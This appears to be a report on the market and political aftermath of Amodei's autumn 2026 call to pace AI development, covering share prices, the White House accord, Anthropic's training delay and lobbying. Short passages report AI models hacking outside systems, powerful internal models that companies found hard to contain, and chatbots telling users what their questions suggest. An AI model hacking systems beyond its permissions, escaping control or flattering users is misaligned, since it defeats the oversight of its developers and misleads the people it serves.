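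Agreeing with the call did not commit anyone to stop anything. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. If the companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. This is probably what Amodei meant when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. American companies that wanted to do joint research in the early 1980s faced a similar obstacle, and Congress changed the law for them in 1984.

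### The market on 14 September

Stock markets were closed when the essay came out. On Monday morning, technology shares split, as shown in this table of mid-morning prices from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

| Share or index | Change by mid-morning |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | −5% to −6% |
| Nvidia | more than −3% |
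| Amazon | about −1.6% |
| Meta | about +1.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split by looking at who pays for data centres and who gets paid. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after it has paid for its operations and its investments:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital expenditure

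Suppose a hyperscaler earns $200 billion in cash from its operations and spends $180 billion on data centres, leaving $20 billion. If the race slows and it cuts that spending to $100 billion, it has $100 billion left, and its existing data centres keep earning. Chip makers and builders receive $80 billion less. Luria predicted that the big cloud companies would "just digest what they have", and compared this to the surge in Amazon's cash flow after it cut back on building warehouses when the pandemic ended.

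This argument has limits under the valuation formula V = C/(r − g). A slowdown raises the hyperscaler's cash flow, C, but lowers its expected growth, g. If investors require a return, r, of 10% and expected growth drops from 6% to 4%, cash flow has to rise by more than half before the company is worth more. In the example, cash flow rises fivefold. For a chip maker, a slowdown lowers both cash flow and expected growth.

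Investors who pushed up Alphabet and Microsoft shares that Monday may have been betting that the hyperscalers would cut spending together. Any of them could already have done so, but a company that stopped building alone risked losing customers to the others, the danger Sundar Pichai had stressed in 2024. If they all slowed together, each could keep the savings and its market position.

### Oil, yields and inflation

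Roytburg also reported other bad news that morning. Brent crude oil had passed $108 a barrel after Houthi attacks in the Middle East, the ten-year Treasury yield had touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

Higher yields raise the return that investors require from shares. If that return goes from 10% to 10.1%, a company expected to grow at 6% loses 2.4% of its value, and one expected to grow at 8% loses 4.8%. Rising yields could explain a good part of the fall in chip shares, because investors expected chip makers to grow fast. But higher yields should also have pulled down Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and expensive oil doesn't help those companies. Their shares rose, which suggests a separate cause that was good for companies buying chips, and the call to slow down is the obvious candidate.

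The gains were all below 2%, though, which is normal for a single share in one morning. Amazon, one of the largest chip buyers, fell. Chip makers may also have fallen because Amodei had asked the government to close off their sales to China, which would hurt them even without a slowdown. The essay was also not the only AI news, as public alarm had been building all week. The evidence suggests that the call to slow down moved money between companies, but it is not enough to reliably estimate how much.

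Something similar happened in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 sent Nvidia's shares down 17% while Meta's rose. Both times, investors seem to have concluded that the industry would buy less computing power, in 2025 because models had become cheap and in 2026 because companies might slow down.

Some analysts doubted that spending was in danger. Dan Ives wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, software companies, Meta and other model developers could use the time to catch up. Luria himself said that the laboratories had not announced a halt to training, and that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down".

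### The replies from Washington

President Trump rejected the idea at once. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to Garekar, adding that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He accepted that AI was advancing fast but denied that it was dangerous. On 14 September he called Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and told him that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

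Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Investors had just raised their valuations of three of the largest companies, which suggested a partial answer, since rules that bound every company equally might save the largest ones money.

David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He also told the companies they could slow down whenever they liked and should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. He suspected they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Any company can hold back its own model, as Sacks said, but competitors may need permission to agree on limits, and Amodei's second step was such an agreement.

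Congress was less hostile but did little. Members were under pressure because the midterm elections were less than seven weeks away and voters were souring on AI and data centres. Some lawmakers proposed measures to prevent the use of AI in biological or nuclear attacks, and others proposed banning superintelligent AI. Congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plan.

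### The reply from Beijing

China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper *Global Times* quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while asking for restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

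Xiang found a weakness in the plan. A government has little reason to join an agreement whose author also wants to cut off its chip supply. Amodei's defence is that an agreement nobody can verify needs a backstop, and that chip controls are one.

The same dispute worries Americans who think a slowdown would give China the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argued in October that it could, because its real advantage was about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months of better research. A country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and Parrack expects this advantage to grow as AI improves. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a ninefold advantage is worth a lead of about 19 months. Amodei estimated that the actual American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the lead evidently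 depends on more than computing power.

Copying might explain part of the difference. If Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, as the White House alleged Moonshot did, slower progress by American companies would also give them less to copy. Parrack's argument is weaker if export controls fail, an objection discussed in the article. SemiAnalysis's estimate that 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips reached China suggests that the controls have partly failed.

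The White House moved towards setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei later welcomed it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump had the heads of the big technology companies to lunch, and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. They were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Nadella attended the lunch, but Microsoft was not among the signatories. The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

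- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that lawmakers might one day make the measures law. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies had to police themselves. That same day he promised never to stifle the growth of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, as Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'*.

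The accord does not limit speed, so it did not grant Amodei's main request. Its third layer resembles the embedded evaluators he proposed, but an auditor who checks whether controls work may see much less than someone with an employee's access. California's SB 1047 would have legally required a yearly outside audit. Two years after its veto, the companies promised something similar, with no penalty for breaking the promise. Huang had dismissed the warnings as overblown but could still sign, which suggests the accord demanded little.

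*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The summer's incidents seem to have influenced the text more than the forecast about the internet did. The clause on hacking describes what had already happened at three of the companies that signed. The call to slow down probably hastened the meeting, since Trump was planning to summon the executives within days of the call.

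### OpenAI after September

In August, a month before Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, again over safety. Altman said the next day that the company was "pacing our progress".

At its developer conference on 29 September, however, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to work more independently, including a personal assistant. While Altman was speaking, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make "confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

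By 17 November, seven weeks after halting GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A delay of a few weeks can be worthwhile if engineers use it to fix a fault, but this one is hard to call a slowdown in progress, because Epoch AI found that the new model roughly tied the highest score on its index.

### Anthropic after September

Anthropic itself had set that record with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei, its chief executive, asked the industry to slow down. The model scored five points above the previous best, about four months of progress at the recent trend. But it was probably well into development by September, and Amodei had written that "progress will still seem fast".

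Just before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said the company was not a safe laboratory. On the 19th, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

On 30 November Amodei announced the first delay that affected training. He wrote that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical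 staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, it gave up about half its lead. The delay is modest compared with the progress of the whole field, since AI's time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks at METR's doubling time. It was a bigger sacrifice than any the other signatories of the accord are known to have made, and it is the clearest effect of the September call. Like Jack Schwartz at DARPA, Amodei could act on his own claim because he controlled the budget.

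Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning. Delaying all of a company's future cash flows by six weeks lowers its value by about 1% if investors require a 10% return, so the rise must have had other causes. Investors may have thought a more careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster or a government ban. Or they may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way for AI to break encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted.

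### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a full pause, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believed it could be built safely. He outlined a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted the law to block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Eleven weeks after his first essay, his three steps had got this far:

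| Step | Progress by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company | Anthropic had begun working with them; OpenAI had promised access; the accord called for outside auditors |
| Common standards and speed limits in democracies | Six companies had agreed to meet about standards, but had set no limits on speed |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

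The speed limit was the newest idea. Under it, a company that had built a significantly more powerful model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic said that it would try a 14-day wait itself. If a company takes T days to get from one such model to the next, and the wait adds w days, it progresses at a fraction of its former speed:

fraction of former speed = T / (T + w)

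If T is 120 days, a 14-day wait slows a company to 90% of its former speed, and a 90-day wait slows it to 57%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could continue other research with the previous model during the wait. Anthropic's trial therefore mainly tests whether the rule is workable.

### Rivals and unreleased models

Over the weekend of Amodei's first essay, the Chinese AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) raised $5 billion by selling new shares and convertible bonds. It must have prepared the sale before the essay came out, so the sale was not a response to it. But investors were willing to fund a company whose shares had collapsed in July, which fits Ives's remark that China was not slowing down.

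On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

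If companies release fewer models but keep training them, progress will appear to slow when it hasn't. Investors and lawmakers who judge the pace of AI by public models would then underestimate it. Holding models back also doesn't limit recursive self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The 14-day wait is the only measure Anthropic announced in November that applies to that use.

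## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, three weeks after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, the S&P 500 reached a record high and Nvidia's shares peaked. By 20 November the index had fallen more than 10% and Nvidia's shares more than 40%. Between those dates, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a stronger model.

### From the October record to early December

The first large falls followed companies' reports on their third quarter.

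| Date | Company | Fall in one day | News just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Meta | 7% | it had spent more cash than it took in |
| 29 October | Alphabet | 12.6% | the same, and slower growth in search advertising |
| 30 October | Intel | almost 29% | a weak forecast, because fewer people are buying PCs |
| 20 November | Nvidia | 13.8% | reports that regulators were examining its accounts |

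Alphabet's shares had their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years ago, losing roughly $500 billion in value. Only Nvidia had ever lost more in a day, in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1. Intel's shares had their worst day since 1974.

According to the Associated Press's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), four out of five companies in the S&P 500 gained on the day in late October when Alphabet's stock fell sharply, and the index would have risen without Alphabet.

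The S&P 500 lost 8.6% in the week ending Friday 20 November (BigGo Finance, *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025*, 2026), and the Nasdaq lost 10%. On Friday alone, an index of chip companies fell 10.7%. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% to $88.30 on their second day of trading.

The S&P 500 then gained 5.6% in a week, its best week since April 2025. Even so, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the index was on track for its worst November since 2008. It rose to 7,404 on 1 December. On 4 December, AI shares fell again and a report showed that American employers had unexpectedly cut jobs in November. The index closed that day at 7,297.07, according to ABC Bourse's *USA* (2026), within half a point of its level a week earlier. By then it had recovered almost half of what it lost between 28 October and 20 November.

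### How a profitable company runs out of cash

Free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, can be negative at a very profitable company. Suppose a company takes in $40 billion more than its running costs in a year and spends $50 billion on chips that last five years. Its free cash flow is

$40 billion − $50 billion = −$10 billion

The company's accounts spread the cost of the chips over five years, at $10 billion a year, so they show a profit of $30 billion before tax. If it buys no chips the next year, its free cash flow rises to $40 billion but its profit is still $30 billion.

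Alphabet's third quarter resembled the first year of this example. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. It still made a profit of $26.2 billion because it deducted only $8.4 billion for wear on equipment it already owned. The new purchases will reduce later profits. If they all lasted five years, the reduction would be about $2.6 billion in each of the next 20 quarters.

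The quarterly figure also overstated the shortage. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) lists $17.4 billion that went into items such as unsold stock, unpaid customer bills and taxes. These items vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and without them free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

The spending plans for 2027 are a better reason to worry. Alphabet's operations generated about $180 billion in cash over the past year, and that cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate it would reach a little over $200 billion next year, while Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion. The other $100 billion would have to come from outside the company. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares.

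Meta's free cash flow was −$2.12 billion. The company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, but it was also creating a new class of shares to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the AI boom now depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

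### The causes that analysts named

Negative free cash flow alone was not enough to cause a fall like Alphabet's. The company had already reported −$5.9 billion for the second quarter, and its shares only dipped (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). Revenue had beaten forecasts that time, but in October it fell slightly short, and search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Meta is a clearer case, because its shares fell 7% even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat forecasts.

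Investors worried about search advertising because AI was improving. Google now puts AI-written answers above its search results, and Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) that people who rely on those answers don't click on ads. He thought Google had to damage its own product or a competitor would. Sundar Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but Google was earning less from each search than analysts had hoped. Tom Davenport of Babson College called the fall in Alphabet's shares an overreaction, since Google has usually found ways to make money from new features.

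Analysts also worried about spending commitments that companies could not easily cancel. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, The Next Web reported in October. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not all due soon. But long leases are harder to cancel than next year's chip orders, and the commitments make it harder for the companies to cut back if sales disappoint.

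Borrowing had also become more expensive. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, and in October the ten-year Treasury yield passed 5.30%, its highest since 2002. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance and lower the value of companies whose profits are expected far in the future. But they cannot explain the two worst days, because the ten-year yield fell by about 0.11 percentage points on both 29 October and 20 November. Rates probably made investors nervous over several weeks, and other news then set off the selling.

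The midterm elections on 3 November added a political risk. According to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and slower construction of data centres. Political Wire, citing CNBC, reported that voters opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. Residents complain about electricity bills, water use and pollution, none of which depends on how good the models are. But a successful campaign against a data centre could still slow AI progress by limiting computing power.

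Nvidia had problems of its own. At the end of October its shares were about 12% below their peak, mostly because investors feared that its biggest customers would have to cut spending in 2027. Then Jensen Huang resigned, the government tightened export controls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, was reported to be examining the company's accounts. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, put the loss since the scandal around Huang at more than 25%, or roughly half of the total fall from the peak. Nvidia's worst day came two days after it reported strong results.

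NPR also describes a fear about circular financing. Nvidia owns shares in customers such as Anthropic and the data centre company CoreWeave, and lends money to AI companies that buy its chips. If one of those customers failed, Nvidia would lose both sales and part of its investment, and other companies that depend on Nvidia could suffer too.

Intel's shares fell for almost the opposite reason from the others, as too much demand for AI hardware had hurt the company. AI data centres were buying so much of the world's memory that laptops and desktops had become much more expensive, so fewer people bought them. According to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026), Intel expected PC shipments to drop 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027. Its data centre revenue had risen nearly 80% in a year. But its shares fell in the same week as Alphabet's, and the fall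 looked like part of the same panic.

### What the models were doing

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a new version of its leading model, on 28 October, the day it published the results that sank its shares. Pichai said the model beat the previous version in almost every area.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on the Epoch index. Anthropic reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%, and the best agent a year earlier had scored 2.5%. This test matters more to investors than most other tests because clients had paid people to do the projects.

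METR reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The Nasdaq fell 5.3% the same day.

Sales were also growing. Google's cloud business more than doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion and widened its profit margin. Anthropic's revenue had grown 45% in a quarter. The investors who sold in October and November therefore had little reason to think that AI had stopped improving or that customers had stopped buying it.

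### Doubting the technology and doubting the return

Investors' doubts about AI can be technical (whether it will keep improving) or financial (whether the companies building it will earn back what they spend). The independent analyst Luke Lango made nearly this distinction on the night of Alphabet's results. In a note quoted in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), he called the company's trouble a "how do we pay for it" problem, not a "nobody wants it" problem.

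A technical doubt usually leads to a financial one, because a company that has borrowed to build data centres needs sales to keep growing. The reverse doesn't hold. If a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years, and investors require a yearly return of r, the equipment has to earn each year

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

If a company buys $50 billion of chips that last five years, it must earn about $13.2 billion a year from them to give investors the 10% annual return they require. Suppose it expects to earn $15 billion a year. If rivals build so many data centres that the price of computing falls by a fifth, it earns $12 billion, a return of about 6%. This can happen even if the models running on those chips are far better than the company planned for.

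Interest rates matter less in this calculation. Raising r from 10% to 11% lifts the required earnings to only about $13.5 billion. Philip Straehl of Morningstar Wealth worried more about prices than rates. In June, shortly before an earlier fall in AI shares, he warned that the expansion of computing power would push down prices and returns, and that chip makers were particularly exposed (Veiga, 2026, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*). Progress in AI can lower prices and returns further, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given answer and strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3 give customers another supplier.

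A crash like this is also possible in Roman and Bertolotti's model of boom and bust, where a market can collapse while the technology keeps improving. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but internet use kept growing.

Chip makers' share prices alone cannot show whether investors fear that AI has stalled or that chip makers' customers will run out of money, since either would reduce chip sales. Software companies that investors expect AI to replace would be a better guide, because their shares should rise if investors believe AI has stalled. Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software, fell 12.8% on 20 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). That fall doesn't suggest investors thought the threat from AI had passed, though it is weak evidence because Intuit had just cut its forecast.

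If investors' doubts last, they can slow technical progress by leaving developers less money for training. There was no sign of this in late October, since Alphabet kept its spending plans and Meta said it would continue to invest aggressively. Anthropic's record share sale also went ahead the day before the worst of the selling.

### "AI bubble" headlines

"AI bubble" should mean that the prices of AI assets have risen far above what those assets will earn, but readers can easily take it to mean that the technology doesn't work. *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting* (Wilkins, 2026) moves from falling share prices to the statement that AI companies "have largely struggled" to make the technology commercially viable. That was hard to argue the day after Alphabet's shares fell, when its cloud business had just doubled its revenue.

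Other wording is ambiguous rather than wrong. Marketplace wrote that investors feared "an AI-driven downturn" at Google, meaning that chatbots might take its advertising income, but a hurried reader could think that AI itself was in trouble. The Associated Press reported concern that AI might not produce as much "profit and productivity" as hoped. Profit is a financial matter, but productivity is partly financial and partly technical, because models can improve for years before companies learn to use them well.

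Nobody seems to have counted how often the press confuses doubts about AI's finances with doubts about its technical progress. As a rough check, seven reports on the falls, two by Associated Press and one each by NPR, Fortune, Axios, Marketplace and TechSpot, give about a dozen reasons for the selling, including cash, debt, interest rates, elections, search advertising and the scandal at Nvidia. None of them mentions stalled models as a reason. *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says that Alphabet's fall did not mean demand for AI was receding. Business reporters thus mostly described the financial doubt correctly, and the confusion comes mainly from the word "bubble" in headlines. Seven reports are too few to represent the whole press, and they leave out social media, where people often share a headline without the article.

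## Who gains from each claim

Most AI investors lost money when share prices fell in autumn 2026, but short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price, made money. Many people who make claims about the pace of AI also gain money, budgets, votes or readers if others believe them. The table lists what each party could gain or lose when people believe a claim, whether or not it is true.

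| Party | Slowdown claim | Acceleration claim | Claim that a rival leads | Call to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | lose expected sales | gain expected sales | gain if customers spend more to catch up; lose if the rival needed few chips | lose expected sales |
| Hyperscalers | lose cloud growth, but can build less | gain customers, but must keep building | lose customers to the rival | gain if all of them cut spending together |
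| Leading laboratories | lose funding | gain funding, but invite regulation | lose investors; gain support for export controls | lose time; gain if rivals must slow down too |
| Open-weight and smaller laboratories | gain, because money buys the leaders less | lose if only the richest can keep up | gain if they are the rival | gain time to catch up; lose if rules bring high fixed costs |
| Software companies | gain if AI threatens their products | lose, unless they sell AI themselves | little effect | gain time to adapt |
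| Short sellers | gain on AI shares | gain on software shares | gain on the leader's shares | gain on chip shares |
| Defence officials | lose a reason for bigger budgets | gain one | gain one | lose, unless the rival slows down too |
| Safety groups | lose attention and donors | gain both | lose, because a race is a reason not to slow down | gain influence |
| Critics of AI | gain credibility | lose credibility | little effect | gain restraint, but also help spread the idea that AI is very powerful |
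| Lawmakers | gain an excuse to wait | gain a reason to act | gain a reason for subsidies and export controls | gain worried voters; risk blame for losing the race |

### Gaining from opposite claims

A party's interests can reverse within months. Hyperscalers had long profited from talk of rapid progress because it brought them cloud customers. But after the September 2026 call to slow down, shares in Alphabet and Microsoft rose while chip shares fell. Roytburg reported that smaller companies dependent on data-centre construction also came under pressure. In February 2026, many software companies' shares fell, then recovered within days, once Anthropic presented some of the companies as partners.

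While they are raising money, the leading laboratories need investors to expect fast progress. Once they are ahead, they may prefer a slower race, as long as their rivals have to slow down too. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch, and in 2026 it asked the industry to slow down. A company could sincerely hold both positions, but each also served Anthropic's interests at the time.

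### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. Erickson writes that Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, produced nearly all of the column when he asked it to pull the evidence together. Claude's role doesn't make the column's charge of regulatory capture more credible, because chatbots often build the case that a user's question suggests.

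On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to what they wanted in return. Sacks had been the White House's AI adviser until March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers.

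One of these requests was for relief from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Sacks said the purpose was to "form a cartel". Companies that agree to hold back new products can all save money without losing customers to each other. Amodei's essay gives Sacks's charge some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

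Sacks also rejected any approval process that would supersede product liability, the rule that a maker must pay for harm its defective product causes. Garekar reported that Sacks thought the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and so had a selfish reason to slow down. If federal approval replaced that liability, a company could pass the government's tests and then be safe from lawsuits. American law already works this way for some products, such as high-risk medical devices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of such a device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety.

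Sacks's last objection was to METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator inside Anthropic. Sacks said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI companies' staff, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. A government inspector with legal powers would address Gyges's complaint that the check is too weak better than the lawsuits Sacks prefers.

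Erickson's column also argues that a law replacing liability with audits would help the largest companies in two ways. If audits and paperwork cost every company $10 million a year, they would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Liability grows roughly with a company's sales, so the largest companies would also save the most from its removal.

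Left-wing critics of the industry make a similar argument. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and a federal law that overrides state ones.

### Replies to the charge

One reply is that the same rules would bind the companies that ask for them. This argument is weak for audits, because a cost that every company pays can still hurt the smallest most. It is stronger for Amodei's proposed speed limit. If a 90-day wait slowed Anthropic to 57% of its former speed, a rival three months behind and outside the law's reach would catch up in about seven months, while competitors under the same law would slow down too.

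Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks them to reduce the burden on firms that are not at the frontier. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up would not face those duties until it could afford them.

Another reply is that many people who warn of danger own no part of the companies. Most of the 27,565 people who signed the 2023 pause letter could not buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, which were both private. Erickson points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested early in Anthropic, also fund many AI safety groups. This gives the two donors a conflict of interest. But a coalition organised by one of these groups, the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic unsafe just before its shares began trading, which is hard to explain as an attempt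 to protect the donors' investments.

Sacks's alternative has a weakness too. Liability loses force when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. If a company has a chance p of causing damage D and can pay at most W, it expects to pay

p × min(D, W)

If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $10 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth. The company therefore has too little reason to be careful, and the gap between damage and payment is widest for the worst disasters.

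Lawmakers can adopt both liability and safety rules. From 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove negligence. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but the Union also has safety rules in the AI Act.

### What the companies spend on politics

Lobbying spending is better evidence than essays of which rules companies want. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* ("The AI giants pour out money on lobbying") relays half-year figures from the *Financial Times*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) and *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) cover the third quarter.

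| Company | Period in 2026 | Spending on federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million, nearly double the figure a year earlier |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million, nearly triple |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier |

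POGO, a watchdog group, counts about $37 million in lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. That total is about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Meta, which Erickson's column describes as the competitor most exposed to capture by Anthropic and OpenAI, spent the most on lobbying of any big technology company that quarter. A wider group of 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying from January to March, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

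The companies and their backers spent more on elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it also aimed to punish lawmakers who promoted state rules.

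Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave the group $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

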